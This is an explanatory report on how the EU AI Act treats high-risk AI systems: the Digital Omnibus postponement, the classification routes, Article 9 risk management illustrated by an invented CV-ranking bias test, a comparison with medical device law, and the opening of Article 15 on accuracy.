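# High-risk AI under the EU AI Act: risk management across the lifecycle and third-party testing of robustness and security

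## Which AI systems are high-risk, and when the duties begin

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a handful of practices, places few duties on most AI systems, and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, or an AI component for a surgical robot, will have to manage the system's risks for as long as it exists, test it, and show before sale that it is accurate, robust and secure. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026, but they now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which are stand-alone systems that count as high-risk because of their use. They apply from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which are products covered by existing EU product law,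 such as medical devices, or safety components of those products.

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems by twelve months from 2 August 2027. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, the Parliament and the Council blamed delays in the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and in the authorities and assessment arrangements that each member state had to set up. They feared that keeping the original dates would raise compliance costs too far.

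The second delay is arguably more serious. Standards are voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways, as Laura Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the original proposal. But the law cannot work without national enforcement structures, and those were not fully in place. Hanane Taidi, who heads the TIC Council, a group representing independent assessment companies, made a similar complaint in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Taidi said that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Until they named them, nobody could formally appoint the bodies that assess AI systems. The TIC Council's members make money from assessments, but the lawmakers' own recitals support the complaint.

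On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. Parliament and Council turned those outer limits into fixed dates. Foxxelabs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines*, a technology firm's blog post, favours the change because companies could hardly plan around a start date that depended on the work of committees outside their control. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date, gives a different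 adoption date, 29 May, but the Official Journal has the June dates.

### The model: European product-safety law

The Act follows a pattern the EU has long used for toys, lifts and pressure equipment. Legislators set out in general terms what a product must achieve. Before selling the product, the manufacturer shows that it meets these requirements and then affixes the CE marking. National authorities check products on the market and can order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw them.

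The AI Act adopts this whole sequence and extends it to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. There is no method for measuring whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly that is as settled as testing the lead in a toy's paint against a fixed limit. This causes some of the problems with standards and testing.

Much of the vocabulary comes from product law too. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the full definitions.

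- The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Most of the duties fall on the provider.
- The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional capacity. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is its deployer.
- Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before sale, that a system meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the provider carries it out alone.
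- A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.
- A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has referenced it, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements it covers.

Providers that sell in the Union have the same duties wherever they are based, whether in California or Lyon. The Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence, national security or scientific research purposes.

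### Stand-alone systems: Annex III

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in a client note, and several of the examples below come from the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

| Area | Examples of uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
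| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding on admissions; scoring exams |
| Employment | Sorting CVs; informing decisions on promotion or dismissal |
| Essential private and public services | Credit scoring; judging eligibility for public benefits |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
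| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine visa or asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research and interpret the law; influencing how people vote |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a use on the list. A program that plans a school's timetable falls outside the list, even though it is used in education.

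Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act ties this exemption to four situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing the human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that only puts CVs into a uniform format could plausibly qualify, but software that ranks the applicants could not. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, as many systems that score individuals do. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour.

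The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before sale, give it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The database will still show which of the four situations a provider relies on, but providers no longer have to file a summary of their grounds or name the countries where they sell the system.

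### AI in regulated products

The other route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two conditions, both of which must hold. First, the system must be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover products including toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Second, the product must be of a kind that needs a third-party conformity assessment. Consumer goods can qualify, although the Commission expects many smart home appliances to fail one condition or the other. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft reads the assessment condition broadly, so that it covers more products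 than businesses may have assumed.

Much depends on the definition of "safety component". Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. European Union lawmakers came to think that this was too unclear and risked covering systems that posed no such danger. A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property. A new Article 6(1a) adds that a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience, quality control and similar functions. Under Article 6(1c), a product that needs outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference does not meet the second condition.

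The class has probably shrunk less than this suggests, because the other limb remains. Article 6(1b) confirms that a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its purpose. The Commission's draft gives the example of a household gas appliance. An AI system that optimises combustion serves energy efficiency, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could cause a carbon monoxide leak, an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure could at most leave the home cold or raise the bill. Providers can influence whether the first limb applies through what they claim for a product, but they have much less control over the second, which depends on how the product behaves when something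 goes wrong.

The definition of a safety component also covers danger to property, but the saving clause in Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether an efficiency tool is a safety component if its failure could wreck expensive equipment but hurt nobody.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, a large group of products, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act applies to Section A products alongside each product's own law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, and the sector's own law is to take up the Act's requirements later. The duties of a company that makes an industrial robot with an AI safety component will therefore be in the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230.

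The Commission still has to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. The new machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Whether machinery gets the consistent level of protection that lawmakers asked for depends on how the Commission drafts the delegated acts.

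A new Article 2(13) addresses duplicate duties for products that stay in Section A. The Commission may limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. A medical device maker that already runs a risk management process under medical device law is an obvious candidate. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027. It must also issue guidelines by 1 August 2027 to help product makers fit AI Act work into their existing risk and quality procedures. Equivalence will be hard to judge, because product laws mostly concern physical safety and few are likely to have an equivalent of, for example, the AI Act's duty to examine data for bias. Article 2(13) does not apply to Annex III systems such as recruitment software.

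### Intended purpose and the unfinished guidelines

Both routes depend heavily on a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. This is difficult to apply to general-purpose systems, because a chatbot can sort CVs even if its provider never mentioned recruitment. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service will not help a provider whose sales material promotes that use.

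Under Article 25, a deployer or distributor also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. For example, an employer that buys a general chatbot and repurposes it to screen job applicants could become a provider.

None of this is final. The Commission was due to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt. It published a draft on 19 May and later extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. It planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The draft appears to have still been the current version in late November. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European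 Union can interpret the Act with authority, but Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) predicts that they will influence how regulators interpret the Act and what they choose to enforce.

### What a high-risk system must satisfy

Once a system is in the class, Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set the requirements it has to meet.

- Article 8 makes compliance with the other seven articles compulsory, in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.
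- Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through the AI system's whole life.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation, complete before sale, from which an authority or notified body can judge compliance.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically over its lifetime.
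- Article 13 requires instructions that let deployers understand the system's output and use it properly.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee, and can override or stop.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

From 2 December 2027, some deployers of Annex III systems must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before using them. The Commission has drafted a template for this assessment and is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027, as Risto Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

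### Systems already on sale

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems from these requirements if they reach the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's bans still apply to these systems.

The Omnibus settled that a product sold many times counts as reaching the market when its first unit does. If a firm lawfully sells the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it may still sell the same type and model to new customers in 2029 with no assessment or certificate, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches a near-identical product in January 2028 must comply in full. Providers with a product almost ready therefore have a reason to make one sale before the deadline.

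Article 111(2) is drafted a little carelessly, because it refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" when different parts of that chapter start to apply on different dates. The sensible reading is that each system's cut-off is the date for its own category, either December 2027 or August 2028.

The Act does not define "significant change". Recital 177 of the 2024 text equates it in substance with "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change after sale that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But providers and authorities are supposed to use the system's first conformity assessment to judge whether a change was planned, and an exempt system never had one. If the maker updates the software every few weeks, the exemption could last for years or end almost at once, depending on how the term is interpreted.

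Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists a later deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the Union's own large IT systems, such as its visa and border databases, if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

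### Three sections out of five

The high-risk rules are in Chapter III of the Act, which has five sections. The Omnibus postponed the first three, which cover classification, requirements, and the obligations of providers, deployers and others. It did not postpone the other two. Section 4, on notifying authorities and notified bodies, has applied since 2 August 2025. Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment, certificates and registration, has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. On a literal reading, the rules for assessing high-risk systems therefore already apply, although the rule that classifies a system as high-risk does not.

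This has no practical effect for providers. A system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. Conformity assessment, by definition, demonstrates that a system fulfils the requirements of Section 2, which do not apply yet. The provider's duty to put a system through assessment is in Section 3. So nobody currently has to undergo an assessment or affix a CE marking under the AI Act. It is less clear whether a notified body could issue a valid certificate early to a provider that wanted one.

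The two sections that were not postponed let member states designate notified bodies and the Commission reference standards as they become available. Lawmakers evidently wanted this preparation to continue. They gave notified bodies that already work under Section A product laws until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the Annex I duties start. They also allowed providers to process sensitive personal data now, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias before the requirements apply.

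### The dispute over the delay

Industry mostly welcomed the extra time. Luke Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were glad of the delay, though they still had to tell customers from August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the lack of final guidance and standards had made the old date unrealistic for many businesses. It also warned that the remaining eighteen months were shorter than they sounded, because a company had to audit its systems, build its risk management, write its documentation and perhaps go through an assessment.

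Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews in November 2025 that the Commission's proposal amounted to deregulation that would benefit almost only large technology companies. Reyna's criticism predates the final law, which replaced the proposal's variable start date with fixed dates and added a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay fixed nothing, because the Act's faults lie in its design. Standards have to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in healthcare may be nearly useless in the other two. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it when the new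 date comes, and in Raposo's phrase everyone merely has "more time to remain uncertain". The Good Lobby, a civil-society group, worries that the people most affected by AI decisions may be the least able to find their way through the regulatory system and challenge those decisions.

Raposo's argument is persuasive for Annex III systems, whose providers got more time but little else. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards had appeared. The argument is less fair to the product side, where the new definition of safety component, the machinery change and Article 2(13) all alter what companies must do. Some of the missing pieces also just needed time. For example, some governments had not yet named an authority.

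Under the first-unit rule, an Annex III system that a company first sells to private customers between 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027 can stay on the market without ever meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Without the delay, all of these systems would have had to comply.

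## The risk management system required by Article 9

Article 9 requires providers of the high-risk systems it covers to look for ways their system could harm people, reduce those risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep doing this for as long as the system exists. The Digital Omnibus changed the date Article 9 starts to apply but not its wording, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page shows.

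The Act's other requirements lower some risks. Better data makes bias less likely, for instance, and human oversight catches some errors. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph legal analysis, describes Article 9 as a backup for the risks that remain. The paper is based on the Commission's 2021 draft, so some of it concerns wording that lawmakers later changed.

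### The steps

"Risk" in the Act means the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 9(2) divides the work into four steps.

1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge under intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
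3. It evaluates other risks that come to light in the data it collects after sale.
4. It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures.

Article 9(5) then requires the remaining ("residual") risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard (a potential source of harm) and for the system as a whole. A system with many hazards could have an acceptable risk for each one and still be too risky overall. If the residual risk is too high, the provider adds measures and assesses it again. Schuett concludes that a provider who cannot reach an acceptable level must stop developing or deploying the system. This is not explicit in the article, but the requirement is hard to interpret any other way.

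The Act does not define "known" or "foreseeable". Schuett would call a risk known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen, including where the provider could learn this with reasonable effort, for example from a public incident database. A foreseeable risk has not yet caused harm, but the provider could identify it. The greater the potential harm, the more effort the provider should have to make to identify the risk. Lawmakers have since changed "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable", which probably makes it easier to argue that an unusual harm falls outside the duty, though the text is still compatible with Schuett's view that the required effort should increase with the potential harm.

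Misuse here mostly means ordinary carelessness. Recital 65 covers uses outside the intended purpose that result from "readily predictable human behaviour", as well as interactions with other AI systems. For example, a recruiter who is short of time might reject everyone below a certain score. Under the recital, providers do not have to retrain a system specifically to counter misuse, but they are encouraged to consider doing so where necessary.

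The Act does not specify how often to repeat the cycle. Schuett thinks two rounds are the minimum, one during development and one before deployment, because a single round could hardly "run throughout the entire lifecycle". A provider that finds only a few minor risks early on could reasonably do less in later rounds.

### The order of measures

Article 9(5) also ranks the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". It then adds mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, train them. Schuett traces this order to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, which puts safe design first, then protective devices, then warnings. If a language model produces abusive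 text, for example, the provider could retrain it, then filter any abusive text it still produces, and then tell deployers about the problem.

The order of these measures makes sense because a warning works only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A provider therefore cannot simply print a caution in the manual when it could have fixed the fault. When it relies on deployers, it has to consider what they are likely to know and where they will use the system. The 2021 draft would also have required providers to tell users about every residual risk they had accepted. The final Act omits that requirement, leaving the general duty to provide information under Article 13 to cover those risks.

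Measures can conflict. Deleting data on ethnic origin, for example, may protect applicants' privacy but makes it harder to check whether the system treats ethnic groups alike. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider such interactions and strike "an appropriate balance" between the requirements.

Under Article 9(9), providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The draft required them to consider whether children were likely to use the system or be affected by it, and did not mention other groups. Article 9(9) prescribes no particular safeguard, but providers must address any harm they identify through the ordinary risk management cycle. Providers of software that scores school exams will almost always need to do this analysis.

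### Gaps in the text

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or "adequate technical information". The Council proposed this limit, which is fair in that a provider cannot answer for everything a customer does. Read literally, though, it has the odd result that a serious risk nobody can reduce is left out of the judgement on acceptability, while a milder one that the provider could fix is included. For example, if most large employers in a city buy the same recruitment tool, an applicant whom the tool underrates may be rejected by all of them, and no single provider can do much about that through design. The exclusion may be narrower than it looks, since a provider can usually reduce a risk at least a little by informing deployers about it.

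Article 9 is also inconsistent about misuse, but the safer reading is that it requires measures against the risks of misuse and risks that emerge after sale. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. On that wording alone, a provider would have to estimate the risks of misuse but not address them. Article 9(5) is broader and calls for eliminating or reducing the risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2 as a whole. Recital 65 also expects mitigation in light of foreseeable misuse.

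The most important gap is in the sentence requiring that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", which does not specify who makes that judgement or by what standard. Schuett points out that Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirements, so providers make the first judgement.

### What testing is for

Article 9(6) requires testing to help the provider choose the right risk management measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements. Providers must test during development as appropriate, and in any event before they place the system on the market or put it into service. Testing may include trials in real-world conditions under Article 60. Schuett sees no problem with hiring an outside firm to do the testing, as long as the provider remains responsible for the result.

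Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric might be the share of applications that a system scores wrongly. A probabilistic threshold allows for chance, for example by requiring 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. The provider must choose both before testing, so it cannot adjust the pass mark to fit the results. The draft spoke of "preliminarily defined" metrics, which Schuett took to reflect the possibility that a metric may later prove unsuitable. The final wording puts more emphasis on defining metrics before testing. The Act sets no figures, so providers choose their own, subject to whatever standards eventually recommend. Article 15 covers methods for testing robustness and security.

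### An invented example: a tool that ranks CVs

This example and all its figures are invented. A company sells a tool that ranks applicants for office jobs. The tool shortlists the top 26%, and a recruiter reviews the result. Another firm's language model produces the scores.

The company starts with a table of hazards. "Probability" is the estimated chance that a qualified applicant exposed to the hazard wrongly loses the opportunity to interview. Severity runs from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical), and hazards that repeatedly affect the same group score higher than those that affect applicants at random.

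| Hazard | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks down foreign schools and unusual phrasing, so applicants from ethnic minorities rank too low | 2% | 3 |
| The tool misreads an unusual CV layout and drops part of the work history | 0.2% | 2 |
| Hurried recruiters reject everyone below the line in one click (foreseeable misuse) | 3% | 2 |
| Applicants under 18 rank too low for apprenticeships because their CVs are short | 5% | 3 |

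Each qualified applicant has a 0.2% chance of losing an interview because of the misread layout. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, the chance that at least one loses an interview this way is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a risk can look small or large depending on which event the provider counts, so the company records both figures.

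Before testing the tool for ethnic bias, the company sets a threshold. Its metric is the share of minority applicants who make the shortlist divided by the share of other applicants who do. The ratio must be at least 0.90, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above 0.80. Neither figure comes from the Act, although 0.80 matches the four-fifths rule, an old rule of thumb in US employment law. The company also requires the tool to agree with experienced recruiters in at least 80% of comparisons between two applicants.

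It then runs 4,000 CVs through the tool, half of them from minority applicants. Recruiters have judged the two halves equally qualified. Ethnic origin is sensitive data, but the Act permits its use for this kind of bias check. The Omnibus extended that permission to deployers, so an employer could repeat the check on its own applicants where strictly necessary.

The tool shortlists 30% of the other applicants and 22% of the minority applicants. The ratio of the minority rate to the other rate is 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.82, so the tool fails. With equal treatment, 26% of each group would have made the shortlist. About 4 in 100 minority applicants therefore lost a place, twice the company's first estimate.

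To find the cause, the company removes one part of the CVs at a time and checks how the scores change. School names and the country of the degree explain most of the gap. The company redesigns the tool to replace both with the level and subject of each degree before the text reaches the language model. On 4,000 new CVs, the tool shortlists 27% of the other applicants and 25% of the minority applicants. The ratio is now 0.93, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.03, and the tool passes. Agreement with the recruiters falls from 84% to 82%, which is still above the limit.

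The company eliminates the apprenticeship hazard by preventing the tool from ranking such vacancies. It cannot rule out that the tool will misread a CV's layout, so the tool flags doubtful CVs for a person to read, which cuts that risk to 0.02%. The company addresses the risk from hurried recruiters by removing the button for rejecting applicants in bulk, showing recruiters a sample of low-ranked CVs, and covering the problem in its instructions and training. It estimates that these measures lower the risk to 1%.

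An applicant exposed to all three remaining hazards now has roughly a 2% chance of wrongly losing an interview, down from about 7%. The company judges each residual risk and the total acceptable. Its written reasons are that the retest no longer shows a clear difference between the groups, recruiters see some of the CVs that the tool ranked low, and removing more information would push accuracy below the limit. It also records that the true ratio could still be as low as 0.83. If employers' data show a wider gap, or the other firm updates its language model, the company will repeat the cycle.

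The retest is consistent with equal treatment but does not prove it. If the measured gap is real, about 1 in 100 qualified minority applicants still loses a place, a risk the company accepted without asking the people affected.

### Systems built on another firm's language model

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment tools of this kind. The researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Under the checklist's Article 9 items, a provider has to explain what triggers a new round of risk management, how likely each kind of misuse is, where in the software it deals with that misuse, and which alternative measures it rejected. It also has to list the foreseeable risks that it cannot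 reasonably reduce and explain why. Recording those risks is a sensible precaution because Article 9(3) is unclear.

The researchers worry most about missing information. The developer of a general-purpose model has to give only a high-level description to the firms that build on it. Only the authorities receive details of the training process and the main design choices. The researchers think the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers does little to narrow the gap. Article 25(4) requires the two sides to settle access to information in a written agreement, but the model contract terms that the Act foresees had not appeared by November 2026. A small software firm may have to negotiate alone with a far larger supplier while remaining legally responsible for the finished system.

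How much this matters depends on the task. A test of selection rates needs only the system's outputs, and Punzi and colleagues themselves list simulated applicant profiles as possible evidence. So a provider can detect a gap in selection rates, and perhaps close it, without seeing inside the model. But it is much harder to explain the gap or predict what the next version of the model will do.

The checklist includes the hardest question, how to define and measure "acceptable residual risk", but leaves providers to answer it. The researchers have not yet tried the checklist with users on working systems.

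Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published *Guía de gestión de riesgos*, a guide to risk management under the Act with use cases throughout and a chapter on proportionality. AESIA's technical guides grew out of a national pilot of an AI "sandbox", a supervised testing programme, according to its *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) draws its methods from general standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, as a stopgap until the European standard on AI risk management is ready.

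### Comparison with medical devices

Makers of medical devices already follow a process similar to the one in Article 9. Under their international standard, ISO 14971, they analyse, evaluate and then control risks, according to *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025). *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the 2021 draft of Article 9 closely followed the wording of the EU's medical device regulation.

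However, the drafters left out the device regulation's definition of reducing risks "as far as possible", which means as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk. Lowering the power of an electrosurgical unit would make it less dangerous, but below a certain level it would no longer work, so the law does not require makers to go that low. Article 9 never mentions benefits. Parliament wanted providers to weigh measures against a system's benefits, and to accept a risk only if it was "reasonably judged" acceptable, but neither wording is in the final text. The final text does use Parliament's "as far as technically feasible" in place of the draft's "as far as possible".

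Article 9 leaves it unclear whether a provider may refuse a feasible measure because it is expensive or makes the system less useful. The phrase "technically feasible" suggests that it may not, but "reasonably" in Article 9(3) and "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) suggest some discretion. A rule with no limit on cost would also be close to unworkable, since a firm can nearly always add one more safeguard.

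The medical device industry has already had this argument. In 2010 the Commission objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider costs, and the 2012 European edition excluded economic considerations. A group representing notified bodies then reported uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a very strict rule encourages firms to hide the trade-offs they make anyway. Their evidence is thin, mostly a position paper and trade advice, but the conclusion is plausible.

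Another difference, which may matter more, is whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. ISO 14971 defines benefit in terms of a person's health, patient care or public health, and the patient who runs the risk usually hopes to gain from the device. A CV-ranking tool mainly saves the employer time, while applicants bear the risk. Even if the Act allowed benefits to count, it would be harder to justify weighing the employer's convenience against applicants' losses.

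Article 9(10) lets firms that must already manage risk under other EU laws combine the two processes. The draft offered this only to banks. The maker of software that detects skin cancer can therefore keep a single risk file. It will already have listed a missed tumour on dark skin as a danger to health, and must now also consider it as possible discrimination. It must also look for risks to other rights, such as privacy, and check that its tests use thresholds it set in advance. Combining the processes removes none of these duties, although the Commission may later limit some of them under Article 2(13).

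### Who decides what is acceptable

In Schuett's reading, a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it. A provider may not just apply its own appetite for risk, because the Act protects the public. But Schuett found no agreed answer to questions such as how fair a system must be, and said guidance was urgently needed.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino would borrow from negligence law, where courts consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how burdensome precautions are, and how far they reduce the usefulness of the activity. They favour the "as low as reasonably practicable" test, under which a firm may skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They concede that technologists are badly placed to make such value judgements, and that companies have an interest in resolving doubts cheaply. They therefore want regulators and the people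 affected to take part in these judgements. Parliament had proposed adding "experts and external stakeholders" to the article, but the phrase went into Recital 65 instead, which is not binding and says providers should involve such people "when relevant".

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which firms pick whichever method of calculation suits them. A firm that collects little data, for example, may observe no harm and report a probability of zero. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. Article 9 does not require this, but a provider that does it will find its conclusion easier to defend.

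Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some systems will meet only the first condition, and their providers should not sell them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), which discusses robots that go on learning after release, similarly argues that doing everything feasible to reduce a risk does not make it acceptable. It holds that the remaining risk must be limited and justified, and that the assessment must stay open to revision.

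### The objection from fundamental rights

Some scholars doubt that this approach suits fundamental rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that the Act pays limited attention to rights because it is mainly a product-safety law, and calls the design of models for assessing risks to rights the Act's "elephant in the room". *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that even if society agreed on how to measure discrimination, how much to tolerate would remain a political choice, and that in some contexts no residual risk to rights is tolerable.

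EU law gives this objection some support. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be proportionate and to respect the essence of that right, as *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes. Accepting that a recruitment tool will discriminate against 1 applicant in 100 sounds quite different from a toy maker accepting a very small chance of a bruise.

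Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already measure harm to rights. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred, and judges routinely assess how serious an interference is. Where money is the wrong unit, one can still rank harms from less to more serious. The researchers also reject the simplest way of combining the two parts of risk, which multiplies the probability P(E) of each harmful event E by its severity s(E) and adds up the results:

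Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

This sum can hide rare but serious harms. On the scale from the CV example, a critical harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000 scores 0.00004, a hundredth of the score for a misread layout. They would therefore consider severity before probability. Where a system interferes with the core of a right, no purpose could outweigh the harm.

This answers the claim that nobody can measure harm to rights, but it gives less support for letting a private company decide how much of that harm to accept. The argument for putting severity first also rests mainly on how lawmakers classified AI systems, and applying it to a provider's own judgement under Article 9 takes a further step in the reasoning.

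Requiring a gap of zero between groups would not work as a general rule either, because human recruiters do not treat all groups exactly alike and no test on a finite number of CVs can prove that a gap is zero. It seems most sensible to read Article 9 as limiting how much error and uncertainty a provider may leave in a system, while discrimination and data protection law still determine whether a particular person was wronged. An employer whose tool passed its test at 0.93 could still lose in court to an applicant whom the tool ranked too low because of a foreign degree.

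## What accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity mean and how they are tested

Article 9 requires providers to set their pass marks before testing, but they still have to decide what to measure. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains no figures and only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) identifies eight separate requirements in the article. Six of them address risks specific to AI, such as poisoned data, so a provider can hardly comply through paperwork alone.

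### Accuracy

The Act does not define accuracy. In ordinary use it means the share of answers that a system gets right, but that figure can be misleading. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate, but its recall, the share of sick patients it finds, is zero. Another common metric is precision, the share of a system's positive results that are correct.

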